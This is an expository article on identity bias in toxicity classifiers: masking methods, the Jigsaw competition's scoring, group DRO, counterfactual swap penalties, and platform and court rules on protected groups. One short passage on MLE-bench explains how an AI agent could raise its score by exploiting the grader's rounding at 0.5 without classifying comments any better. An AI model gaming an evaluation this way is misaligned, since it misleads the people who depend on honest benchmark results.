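A penalty on "gay" does not cover the words that often appear near it. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, call these words proxies, and their method, D-BIAS, masks the proxies as well as the names in the training comments. To find proxies, they measure how much more often a word w occurs with a name a than chance would predict:

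nPMI(w, a) = log[p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a))] / −log p(w, a).

nPMI is 0 if the two words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 20 contain "gay", 30 contain "marriage" and 10 contain both. If the words were independent, we would expect fewer than one comment to contain both. The nPMI here is about 0.61. D-BIAS masks every word whose nPMI with at least one listed name reaches a threshold, which the team chose by accuracy on a validation set.

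They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and tested it on template sentences. Plain BERT flagged nearly every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Masking only the group names during training did not help, but D-BIAS cut the false positive rate for both words by over 60%. Averaged over all the names, the rate was 7.3% for plain BERT, 7.7% with the names masked and 1.8% with D-BIAS. Masking 30% of all words at random did not help either, so the choice of words mattered.

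Deletion worked for Kennedy and colleagues partly because they also removed the names from the test texts. Panda and colleagues' test sentences still contained the names, which BERT had already learned in pretraining. Panda and colleagues suspect that pretraining, in which BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words around them, leads it to associate a name closely with its proxies. If so, a model that learns to treat the proxies as toxic may also treat "gay" as toxic, even though the word never appeared in a toxic training comment.

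The improvement was smaller on real comments, where the average false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. But accuracy on comments with listed names fell by about a percentage point, which implies that the model missed more toxic ones. This may be because the proxies for "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", and masking those hides real evidence of abuse. The model can still detect a group from proxies below the threshold, from phrases whose separate words are not proxies, and from substitutes that rarely appear with the listed name.

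### Hiding or predicting the group inside the network

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the network's internal representation of the text, whichever words carried it. An encoder g turns the text into a list of numbers. A classifier h uses them to predict toxicity, while an adversary a uses them to guess the group. Training seeks

min over g and h, max over a, of [J(h(g(x)), y) − J(a(g(x)), z)],

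where J is the usual loss, y is the toxicity label and z is the group. The adversary tries to guess correctly, and the encoder is penalised when it succeeds.

If the encoder removed all information about group identity, the classifier could not tell "women cannot drive" from "children cannot drive", which is the same problem that deleting group names causes. If the encoder was trained against a weak adversary, the information might still be there in a form that the adversary could not detect. Liu and Avci add that removing attributes from a network's internal representation is unstable.

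Panda and colleagues compared D-BIAS with two related methods, INLP and R-LACE, on predicting occupations from biographies. INLP and R-LACE remove the directions in a network's internal vectors that reveal gender. The typical difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions was 14.5 percentage points for plain BERT and just over 11 for both INLP and R-LACE. Masking the gendered words gave 10.3, so INLP and R-LACE did no better than this simpler method. D-BIAS gave 8.8.

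Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, did the opposite and trained a network to predict the group. Their recurrent network predicts a comment's toxicity and which of nine identities it mentions, using the same internal layers for both tasks. They hoped that it would learn to treat "gay" as evidence for the identity task and "gross" as evidence for the toxicity task. The loss is

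Σₙ βₙ [0.6 J(toxicity) + 0.4 Σₖ J(identity k)],

where βₙ is 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others.

On Civil Comments, a score combining the AUCs for the nine groups rose from 0.933 for the best ordinary network to 0.941. BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments about a group get higher toxicity scores than toxic comments about other things, improved by about 5% to 7% for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people.

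The experiment cannot show that predicting identities caused the gain, because the ordinary networks were trained without counting harmless identity comments three times. That is a form of instance weighting, which reduces bias by itself. The loss also does not penalise the toxicity output for using identity information, which the shared layers make easy to find. Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge that the model is inflexible when new identities appear.

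### Adding subjectivity as evidence

Zhao and colleagues object to teaching a model to ignore group names, and their SS-BERT instead gives it more information to use alongside them. They noticed that, among comments containing group names, those BERT correctly flagged tended to be more subjective than those it flagged by mistake. SS-BERT therefore attaches a subjectivity score to each comment as an extra token, which the network uses only if the comment contains one of Kennedy and colleagues' 25 names. Training does not penalise the model for relying on the name.

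One version gets the score from a dictionary of subjective words. The other compares the comment with the opening of the Wikipedia article about the group, on the assumption that a comment unlike an encyclopedia entry is more subjective. This second version scores "women cannot drive" at 0.40 and "children cannot drive" at 0.29.

The Wikipedia version raised F1 from 76.4 to 80.0 on 42,000 tweets, and by 0.2 to 1.6 points on three other datasets. On the tweets, false positives fell from 227 to 134, while missed toxic tweets rose from 78 to 101. Subjectivity probably doesn't explain all of this. Only about 4% of the tweets contained a listed name, or roughly 180 in the test set, so the token would have had to correct about half of those to remove 93 false positives. The model had probably also become less likely to flag tweets in general.

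Subjectivity is itself only a clue to toxicity, and people can express contempt as if it were fact. The dictionary gave "no wonder this races achieve nothing" a subjectivity of 0, and SS-BERT did not flag the comment as toxic.

### Does a low importance score mean that the model reads the context?

A low importance score for a name does not show that a model uses the name's context. A model that deletes all listed names from its input cannot use their context, yet it gives each one an importance of exactly zero.

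A model that uses context well could also get a score of zero. Suppose "gay" raises s by 2 among hostile neighbours and lowers it by 2 among friendly ones. If the sampled neighbours are half hostile and half friendly, φ is zero, and the penalty is the same as for the model that deletes the names.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested importance scores in practice and found that the better ones were informative within a single model. They ranked 4,000 predictions from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by how important the racial group words were. Swapping the group changed the predicted probability by an average of 5 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half.

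The importance scores were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No importance measure consistently did as well as simply swapping groups in a set of validation comments and recording the change. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model's importance scores behave, which makes them hard to compare between models.

They also trained models with penalties on several kinds of importance score. The penalties consistently reduced the gaps between groups' false negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. One of these scores was attention, the weights that a network uses to combine information from different words. When they penalised it, attention became much worse at revealing which predictions were still biased. Occlusion remained useful, so a developer who penalises one measure can check the result with another.

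Still catching hate speech about the listed groups after the penalty is better evidence that a model uses context. Kennedy and colleagues' model had a recall of 69%, against 60% with deletion, which suggests that it kept some useful information from the names. They describe it as sensitive to context only "to a degree". Their example of a remaining difficulty is a Gab post that mentions that Donald Trump was criticised for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was telling the truth. To recognise the post as hateful, a model has to connect the second sentence to the insult reported in the first.

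## What did the Jigsaw unintended-bias competition show?

The best entries in the competition combined several pretrained language models and gave extra weight in training to comments about groups. They did well on comments about nine well-known groups, the only groups that counted towards the score. But the results do not show how much of this came from better language models and how much from debiasing.

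Jigsaw launched the competition in April 2019 on Kaggle, a site where teams build predictive models to compete for prizes. Entrants predicted the toxicity of comments that Jigsaw had labelled from the Civil Comments archive. TensorFlow's *jigsaw_unintended_bias* dataset lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 each. Teams could check their scores on the first test set during the competition, and the second decided the final ranking.

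About 250,000 training comments in the first release also had labels for the groups they mentioned, according to VentureBeat. The test file contained only the text of each comment, as Packt's *What is in the data?* explains. A team could therefore use identity labels to train its model but not to classify the test comments.

### A score that favours the worst group

The scoring formula combined overall AUC with Borkan and colleagues' three group AUCs: subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC (low when a model overrates harmless comments about a group) and BNSP AUC (low when it underrates toxic ones). The final score was

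score = ¼ AUC + ¼ M(subgroup) + ¼ M(BPSN) + ¼ M(BNSP),

where M is a power mean over the nine groups:

M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9]^(1/p), with p = −5.

Here m₁ to m₉ are the AUCs for the groups. With p = 1, M would be the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest of the nine values.

Suppose eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.922, but the power mean is about 0.888. A small increase in the worst group's AUC would raise the power mean about six times as much as the same increase in one of the other groups.

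The penalty was milder on real results because the groups' AUCs were closer together. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained BERT on a sample of the competition data and got BPSN AUCs between 0.85 and 0.955. The ordinary average of their nine values is 0.903 and the power mean is 0.899, so a team's score fell only slightly if its model did worse on one group than on the others.

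The nine groups were men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. Jigsaw scored only identities with more than 500 examples in the two test sets combined, according to Unitary's *Detoxify*, a collection of toxicity classifiers trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. This rule made each AUC more reliable but excluded transgender people, a frequent target of abuse.

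### What the leading teams did

The winners used BERT and weighted the training data by identity, according to Conversation AI. Most of the details come from code and notes that entrants published.

Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* describes the second-place team's loss function, which Unitary adapted for its own model. The network learned to predict both a comment's toxicity and the identities it mentioned, and the loss gave more weight to toxicity errors on comments with identity labels. Vaidya and colleagues combined the same two techniques in their recurrent network.

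The third-placed team relied heavily on combining different models. sakami0000's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* contains the code for its BERT, GPT-2 and recurrent networks. By default, the code for the language models discarded half of the harmless comments to raise the share of toxic ones in the training data. Some models could also train on comments from Jigsaw's earlier Wikipedia competition. A program then searched for the best weights for averaging the models' scores, making 300 attempts on each of ten random splits of the validation data.

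Another entrant, yurayli, finished in the top 5% and reports in *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* that reducing the bias required a custom loss or sample weighting. yurayli also trained the model on the share of raters who found a comment toxic, which carries more information than a plain "toxic" label.

### Better language models or better debiasing?

The scores were close together. The table combines figures from Unitary, Packt's *Transformer-based solution* (which gives scores for entries submitted after the deadline), and CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019).

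| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner | 0.9473 |
| Late entry combining two BERTs, GPT-2 and XLNet (another pretrained model) | 0.9466 |
| Late entry with one large BERT | 0.9439 |
| Late entry with one smaller BERT | 0.9430 |
| Unitary's single RoBERTa | 0.9364 |
| 1,034th place | 0.934 |
| 2,111th place | 0.911 |

A student entry that used no pretrained networks came 1,056th out of 3,165 teams, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unintended-Bias-in-Toxicity-Classification*. That rank implies a score of about 0.934, which is 0.013 below the winner's. A single smaller BERT made up about two-thirds of that difference, which suggests that pretraining helped a lot. But the smaller BERT may also have used identity weights, and Unitary's RoBERTa did worse even though its loss was designed to reduce bias.

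*Toxicity Classification*, one team's notes on what appears to be an entry in this competition, gives a more direct comparison. It reports leaderboard scores of 0.935 to 0.938 for single recurrent networks and about 0.942 for single BERT models. Averaging five BERTs raised the score to 0.943, and adding three recurrent networks raised it to 0.944. Pretraining thus added about 0.005 and averaging another 0.002.

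The best available estimate of the gain from debiasing is 0.008, the margin by which Vaidya and colleagues' network beat the best ordinary network. The experiments differ too much to divide the gains exactly, but identity-aware training seems to have contributed at least as much as a better language model.

Better language models also reduce some of the bias without any debiasing. When Bikkanur and Zorian replaced a small recurrent network with BERT, overall AUC rose only from 0.927 to 0.930, but subgroup AUC rose from 0.783 to 0.848 for comments about gay people and from 0.787 to 0.842 for comments about black people. Toxic and harmless comments about a group share the group's name, so they are hard to tell apart by vocabulary alone. BERT therefore probably made better use of the other words.

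That improvement has limits. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* compares models trained under similar conditions without identity weighting. The power mean of BPSN AUC was 0.788 for the weakest convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. It was 0.876 for a recurrent network and between 0.874 and 0.901 for the relatives of BERT. HateBERT, which was also pretrained on abusive Reddit posts, scored 0.892, while the much smaller ALBERT scored 0.900.

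Four versions of RoBERTa with different loss functions scored between 0.890 and 0.901. The loss functions were meant to deal with the shortage of toxic comments, and none used identity labels. The best version used focal loss, which gives less weight to comments the model already classifies well. Its BNSP power mean was 0.960, well above its BPSN figure of 0.901, so it was still more likely to overrate harmless comments about identity groups than to underrate toxic ones.

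### Doing better by leaving the groups out

Bikkanur and Zorian also tried removing comments about identity groups from the training data. They trained one BERT model on 360,975 ordinary comments and another on the same number of comments with no identity label above a low threshold. The filter probably missed some comments about groups, because most Civil Comments have no identity labels and the team's counts suggest that it treated unlabelled comments as mentioning no group.

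| Group | Measure | Ordinary training data | Comments about groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | Subgroup AUC | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| Gay people | BPSN AUC | 0.87 | 0.944 |
| Gay people | BNSP AUC | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| Black people | Subgroup AUC | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Black people | BPSN AUC | 0.85 | 0.913 |
| Black people | BNSP AUC | 0.977 | 0.955 |

With the comments removed, BERT gave lower scores to harmless comments about these groups, but also to toxic ones. It became worse at telling the two apart for seven of the nine groups and stayed the same for the other two. Bikkanur and Zorian conclude that a classifier needs biased training data to be accurate. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a classifier needs examples of people talking both kindly and abusively about groups. Those examples need not be as skewed as those in the archive.

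The competition's formula would have given a higher score to the model that had learned less about groups. Applied to the published AUCs, it gives about 0.936 for the model trained without the comments and 0.934 for the model trained with them. The difference is small and comes from one training run of each model, but it goes in the wrong direction if the aim is to recognise abuse of a group. The large improvement in BPSN AUC outweighed losses in the other two group measures, so a team could raise its score partly by making its model less responsive to group names.

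### What the design could not show

The teams knew which nine identities would be used in scoring and could adjust their weights to those groups, so success on the test set would not show that a model had learned anything about other identities. The training and test comments also came from the same archive and covered the same sites and years, so they shared topics, slang and targets of abuse. A shortcut that worked in training would therefore usually work on the test set too.

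The formula also did not test the effect of swapping one group's name for another, so it could not measure how a model would score an unusual sentence that names a group, such as "My gay plumber was late".

Unitary's RoBERTa model gave lower toxicity scores to harmless sentences with identity terms, and it scored "Women are not as smart as men", which contains no swear word, at 91%. But Unitary warns that even this model tends to flag any comment with an insulting word, whatever the writer's intent. For example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7%, compared with 0.05% without "stupid". The competition's group measures could not have revealed this fault, because the sentence mentions no group.

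### The competition as a task for AI agents

MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, including this one, and compares their results with the human leaderboards. It keeps the nine identities and the scoring formula, but a published version of its grading code rounds each predicted score to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs.

Rounding changes what the formula measures. If every prediction is 0 or 1, most pairs of comments are ties, which count as half correct, and

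AUC = ½ (share of toxic comments flagged + share of harmless comments not flagged).

If a model gives 0.45 to every toxic comment and 0.05 to every harmless one, its AUC is 1.0, but rounding turns every prediction into 0 and lowers the AUC to 0.5. An agent could therefore raise its score by moving predictions across 0.5 without ranking the comments any better. Scores calculated from rounded predictions depend on this threshold and are not comparable with those from 2019.

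### CivilComments in WILDS

Machine-learning researchers know the comments with identity labels better as CivilComments, a dataset in the *WILDS* benchmark. *WILDS* replaced the competition's formula with worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of sixteen groups. Each group pairs one of eight identities with one of the two toxicity labels, toxic or non-toxic.

Worst-group accuracy makes some failures much easier to see. Only 8% of the comments in the full archive are toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 92% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. In the benchmark's own experiments, a compact version of BERT with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

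One remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst:

min over θ, max over g, of L_g(θ).

θ stands for the model's internal weights, and L_g is its average loss on group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. After each step it multiplies that weight by exp(ηL_g), where η controls the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η at 1, their new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69, so the next step of training concentrates on the second group.

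In the *WILDS* experiments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0% and lowered average accuracy to 89.9%. Group DRO's added complexity may not be necessary, since simple resampling did slightly better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

### Training without identity labels

Identity labels are expensive, and developers can collect them only for groups that someone has thought of. Just Train Twice is meant to work without them. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second model, giving several times the usual weight to the training comments that the first one misclassified. If the first model has learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, its mistakes should include many harmless comments containing the word.

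Idrissi and colleagues found that Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.8%, 6.5 points better than ordinary training. But sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, with no attempt to find difficult groups, gave 67.5%. Toxic comments are rare, so many of the first model's mistakes are probably toxic comments it missed. Repeating them in training may help mainly by balancing the labels, which would explain why the two results are so close. Just Train Twice also needs fewer identity labels, but it normally still uses them on a validation set to choose its settings.

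Last-layer retraining is based on the idea that ordinary training may already have taught a network the useful features along with the shortcuts. A developer retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the features into a score, on a small dataset balanced by label and identity. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and reported a worst-group accuracy of about 70% on CivilComments, similar to group DRO.

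If so little retraining is enough, part of the original problem was how the network weighted its features. But the retrained layer may just give less weight to the features for group names, which would also raise the benchmark score. These figures also come from BERT-sized models from 2020 to 2022, which are tiny by 2026 standards. For those models, methods as different as resampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining all reached only about 70% accuracy on the worst group.

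## When should changing the group change the verdict?

Changing the group should change the verdict when it changes what a sentence means or does. For example, "That's so gay" uses a group's name as an insult, while "That's so straight" does not. Swap methods don't account for this, so they wrongly teach the classifier to give both versions of a sentence the same label even when the label should change.

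Garg and colleagues call such a swap an asymmetric counterfactual. A classifier with a swap gap of zero gives both sentences the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither, and the classifier must get one of them wrong.

### Four kinds of asymmetry

Some insults, such as "That's so gay", are built from a group's name. "Straight" isn't used that way, so "That's so straight" is odd but harmless.

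Some accusations are tied to one group. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) give the example of calling a Muslim a terrorist because of his religion. If "Jew" replaces "Muslim", the sentence no longer repeats a common stereotype. Their later paper includes a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but not if "women" does.

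Other phrases get their force from history. "Black power" was a slogan of black Americans demanding equality, and "white power" is a slogan of white supremacists, so the swap turns a harmless phrase into a toxic one. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the words most characteristic of hate speech against each group and found "oven" and "gas" among the top ten for Jews. Because of the Holocaust, a joke about ovens can threaten Jews in a way it could not threaten Canadians.

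Reclaimed words are harder because the verdict depends on the speaker. Many people proudly call themselves "queer", while others still use the word as an insult. A swap changes only the text, so it cannot represent this difference, and neither can a classifier that sees only the text. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had not let its algorithms delete many slurs automatically, because the algorithms could not easily detect when a community was using a slur positively.

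### What indifference costs

Garg and colleagues compared their strongest pairing model (λ = 5) with the unrepaired classifier on toxic comments that named a group. The pairing model missed 83 comments that the unrepaired classifier caught, and caught 20 that the unrepaired classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, and that none of the 20 did.

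In many of the other 56 losses, the group's name had probably lifted a moderately abusive comment over the threshold of 0.5, and the comment fell back below it once the name stopped adding to the score. A lower threshold could recover some of these comments but would also produce more false positives. It would not help with "That's so gay", because a threshold low enough to flag that comment would also flag "That's so straight".

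The table shows how each method affected toxic comments. The last column is the average difference between two groups in the share of toxic comments caught.

| Method | Swap gap on toxic comments | Difference in detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.155 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.104 |
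| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.004 | 0.112 |

The methods that nearly closed the swap gap treat group names almost identically, but they made detection less equal. This can happen because people attack different groups in different ways. If abuse of one group often consists of little more than its name, and abuse of another usually includes swear words, a classifier that ignores names will miss more of the abuse aimed at the first group.

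These methods also flagged fewer harmless comments that named a group, so a strong penalty means fewer false alarms but more missed abuse. The weakest penalty may be the best compromise because it halved the swap gap on harmless forum comments without making detection less equal.

### Why sparing the toxic comments did not help

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric swaps to be rarer among harmless comments. If a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to one group, most swaps make it harmless. A harmless comment becomes toxic only in the few swaps that name a stereotyped group. The researchers therefore trained a version with the penalty applied only to harmless comments, hoping that it would still distinguish between groups in toxic ones.

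With λ at 1, the swap gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as much as it did with the full penalty.

This happens because the network uses the same vector for a word in every comment. The easiest way to give "My gay neighbour fixed our fence" and its "straight" version the same score is to make the vectors for "gay" and "straight" alike. The network then receives nearly the same input for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", even though the penalty applied only to harmless comments. At λ = 5, the full penalty raised the average cosine similarity between identity terms from 0.25 to 0.87, and the penalty on harmless comments alone raised it to 0.81.

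The restriction also lets some asymmetric pairs through, because a harmless comment can have a toxic copy. Suppose the training set contains only "That's so gay", labelled toxic, and "That's so straight", labelled harmless. Each is the other's copy, and the network can give them any scores. Minimising the loss under the full penalty gives

f(gay) = 1 − 2λ and f(straight) = 2λ, for λ up to 0.25,

and 0.5 for both sentences at any higher λ. With λ at 0.05, the scores are 0.90 and 0.10, so the network still tells the sentences apart. Penalising only the harmless sentence halves the total penalty and changes the scores to 1 − λ and λ, for λ up to 0.5. At λ = 1, both sentences still score 0.5.

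A network that represents each word according to its context might avoid the problem, but the evidence from BERT is not encouraging. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty that paired harmless Gab posts with all their swaps. On sentences that expressed stereotypes, the penalty reduced the average gap between the originals and their swapped versions from 2.22 to 0.76. On template sentences, where the group should make no difference, the gap hardly changed. The penalty had made BERT less sensitive to the group mainly in the sentences where the group was more likely to matter.

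### Keeping only the likely swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues designed their GPT-2 filter, which drops swaps less probable than the original, to keep asymmetric pairs out of the penalty. They applied it to hateful and harmless posts alike. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁).

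The candidates for each swap come from a list of 77 terms. If GPT-2 assigns a sentence its highest probability with the original group, the sentence gets no swaps, so the classifier can still treat it as a special case.

To check that probability detects stereotypes, the researchers scored about two million Gab posts that each named one group. The original group was the most probable choice in 2.9% of them. Each post had 64 alternatives, so random ranking would have given about 1.5%. The researchers then hid the group's name in 500 of these posts and tried to guess it from four options. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the rest of the sentence usually indicated which group had been named.

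Pairing with the filter prevented the loss of F1 on Gab and raised F1 on Stormfront posts from 78.5 to 82.0. It is much less clear whether the filter preserves the asymmetries, because the gap on stereotype sentences fell to 0.75 on Gab, about as far as it did without the filter.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues interpreted this kind of result in opposite ways. In the 2020 version of their work, they expected a fair model to keep a large gap on stereotype sentences, since changing the group changes their meaning. With a recurrent network trained on Stormfront, the gap instead fell from 0.50 to 0.04, and they acknowledged that their method had not increased it. They suggested that this was partly because stereotypes are not always hateful. In the 2021 paper, they counted a smaller gap on the same kind of sentence as an improvement. The 2020 explanation is reasonable, since a hate speech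 classifier should give a mild stereotype a low score whichever group it names. But it also means that these sentences are a poor test. A better test would use pairs in which only one version is hateful and count how many the classifier separates.

The filter also misses some pairs it should discard, because it only requires the copy to be at least as probable as the original comment. GPT-2 would probably assign a higher probability to "That's so gay" than to "That's so straight". If the training comment is "That's so gay", the filter discards the "straight" copy, as intended. If the training comment is "That's so straight", the filter keeps the "gay" copy, and the penalty pulls the two scores together. Requiring the two probabilities to be close would remove this pair in both cases.

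People can also judge the swaps. Fryer and colleagues asked raters whether each rewritten comment should keep the original's toxicity label, and told them to consider whether a classifier would cause harm by treating the two texts differently. This is slower than using a filter, but it addresses the right question. It also requires raters to have a view on what counts as harm, and people disagree morally about that.

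### Should the same words get the same verdict?

Two sentences might deserve different verdicts because they mean different things or because they target different groups, and these reasons are easy to confuse. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ in meaning, because only the first is an insult. People who want every group treated alike can accept different verdicts here, because the two sentences are different acts. The dispute is about sentences such as "I hate black people" and "I hate white people", which express the same hostility towards different targets.

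The argument for judging attacks on different groups alike is that a rule against attacking people for their race should protect people of every race. A moderator who protects some groups more than others must first rank them, and people can dispute the ranking. Power also varies by place and within groups. Yoder and colleagues found that much of the vocabulary characteristic of hate speech against white people mocks either the poor or women who have relationships with black men.

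The argument for letting the verdict depend on the group is that an attack's harm depends on how else the target is treated. Yoder and colleagues summarise theorists who hold that an attack on a marginalised group recalls a history of violence and carries a threat of more, while an attack on a dominant group does not. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that falsely assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than falsely assuming it of an atheist. They add that moderators usually decide how urgently to review a post, not simply whether to remove it, so relative harm matters even when two posts both break the rules.

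Jigsaw's definition of toxicity partly supports each side. Whether a comment is rude or disrespectful depends mostly on what the writer does, but whether it is likely to make someone leave the discussion depends on the reader, who may have received a hundred similar comments that month.

The text alone does not show when changing the group should change the verdict. Yoder and colleagues tested whether hate speech against dominant groups differs enough to confuse classifiers. Removing it from the training and test data significantly improved results on two of seven datasets, but so did removing hate speech against a comparison set of other groups. They conclude that differences in severity probably depend on interpretation by people who know the society. A developer who wants a classifier to account for a group's vulnerability must therefore include that judgement in the labels.

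Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They also tested 2024 models on their own questions, some of which ask which of two statements is more harmful. Telling the models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognising differences that mattered. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences led the models to distinguish between groups where they should not.

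### What platforms and courts have chosen

Most large platforms' rules protect majority and minority groups alike. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* protects people by attributes such as race, religion and sexual orientation, and X forbids attacks based on similar attributes. In 2020, Reddit introduced a rule that did not protect majority groups, but dropped that clause within days. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* recounts the objections that women are a majority in most countries and that a religious or ethnic minority may rule over the majority.

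Facebook kept symmetrical rules but changed how it enforced them. In an internal document from April 2020, the company estimated that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust towards white people and men, according to The Washington Post. Yet its researchers had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts, and almost all of the ten rated worst attacked minorities. One of the ten was a violent comment about white people, which suggests users considered the severity of the attack as well as its target.

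The researchers proposed that software should automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people, while still deleting threats against anyone. Executives refused, partly because attacks on women and Mexicans would no longer be deleted automatically. But they agreed to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which users could still report. *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that the company was no longer treating speech about different races, sexes and nationalities equally.

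Meta's current *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, combines both approaches. It protects every race and religion in the same words, but bans particular stereotypes with a violent history, such as comparing black people to farm equipment. It defines slurs partly by their link to past oppression, and lets people apply slurs to themselves if the intention is clear.

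Meta's rules also treat groups differently for reasons other than protecting the vulnerable. They forbid calling people mentally ill because of their religion, but allow it because of their gender or sexual orientation. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that such exceptions let users target women, immigrants, and gay and transgender people in ways that Meta prohibits for other groups. As written, the mental illness exception also covers straight people, but Meta justifies it by pointing to political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people.

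In February 2025, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled unanimously that the crime of racial insult does not cover insults to white people for their skin colour, although the wording of the law does not distinguish between racial groups. Richter (2025), in *STJ rejeita tese do racismo reverso de pessoas negras contra brancas*, reports that the ordinary law of insult applies to such cases instead. The racial insult statute, as quoted in a study by Faculdade Baiana de Direito, punishes insulting "someone" because of race, colour, ethnicity or national origin. Prosecutors had used it against a black man who called a white man a white-headed European slaver. A lower court had accepted that anyone could be a victim of the crime. The federal public defender's office, DPU (2024), argued that this reading ignored which groups had historically suffered segregation and violence.

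A developer therefore needs to know which rules the classifier will apply before choosing which group names to swap. "Muslims are mentally ill" breaks Meta's policy but "gay people are mentally ill" does not, so a classifier that enforces that policy should give the two sentences different scores. A classifier built on Jigsaw's definition should score both as toxic.

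## Do the fixes reach groups that were not on the list?

The fixes have only a weak effect on unlisted groups. In the most direct experiment, a penalty cut the swap gap by 99% for listed words but by about 16% for words kept out of training. Similarly, Perspective's results for comments about black and Asian people had not improved when Jigsaw added harmless text about other groups.

### Twelve words kept back

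Dixon and colleagues' list has 50 identity terms, 47 of them single words. Garg and colleagues picked 35 of those 47 at random for training. They also tested the classifiers on the other 12 words and on three two-word phrases, which blindness cannot replace with its placeholder. The table shows the swap gap on short, harmless forum comments.

| Method | Listed terms | Held-out terms | Reduction, listed | Reduction, held-out |
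|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.140 | 0.091 | – | – |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 100% | 1% |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 9% | 4% |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 49% | 14% |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 95% | 8% |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 99% | 16% |

Pairing generalises better than blindness, as Garg and colleagues conclude, but the benefit is small. Making the penalty weight λ a hundred times larger nearly closed the gap for listed words but hardly changed it for held-out ones. If pairing had taught the network a general rule about group names, the larger penalty should have helped the held-out words too.

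The unrepaired classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a score of only 0.04, so there was no prejudice against the held-out word "Christian" to remove. The sentence scored 0.14 under the strongest pairing, the same as "Some people are gay", but this doesn't show that the fix transferred. Under blindness it scored 0.16, while the same sentence with any listed name scored 0.61. A test that only swaps held-out words for one another would not detect that difference.

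The experiment used 12 words, one random split and convolutional networks from 2018. The held-out words also started with a smaller gap, and a split that held out "gay" could have given a very different result.

### What related words share inside a network

In a network like Garg and colleagues', each word has its own vector, and later layers combine the vectors into a score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a word adds w · v to the score, where v is the word's vector and w is a set of weights that all words share. If w is (1, 1) and the vectors for "gay" and "bisexual" are (1, 2) and (1, 1), then "gay" adds 3 to the score and "bisexual" adds 2.

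Training can cancel the effect of "gay" by changing its vector to (0, 0), which leaves "bisexual" adding 2. Or it can change the shared weights to (1, −0.5), which also cuts the effect of "bisexual" to 0.5. The second change reaches terms that were not on the list, but it also alters the effect of every insult, so it is likely to make the classifier less accurate. Garg and colleagues' network seems to have relied heavily on the first kind of change, since pairing made the vectors of the identity terms much more alike.

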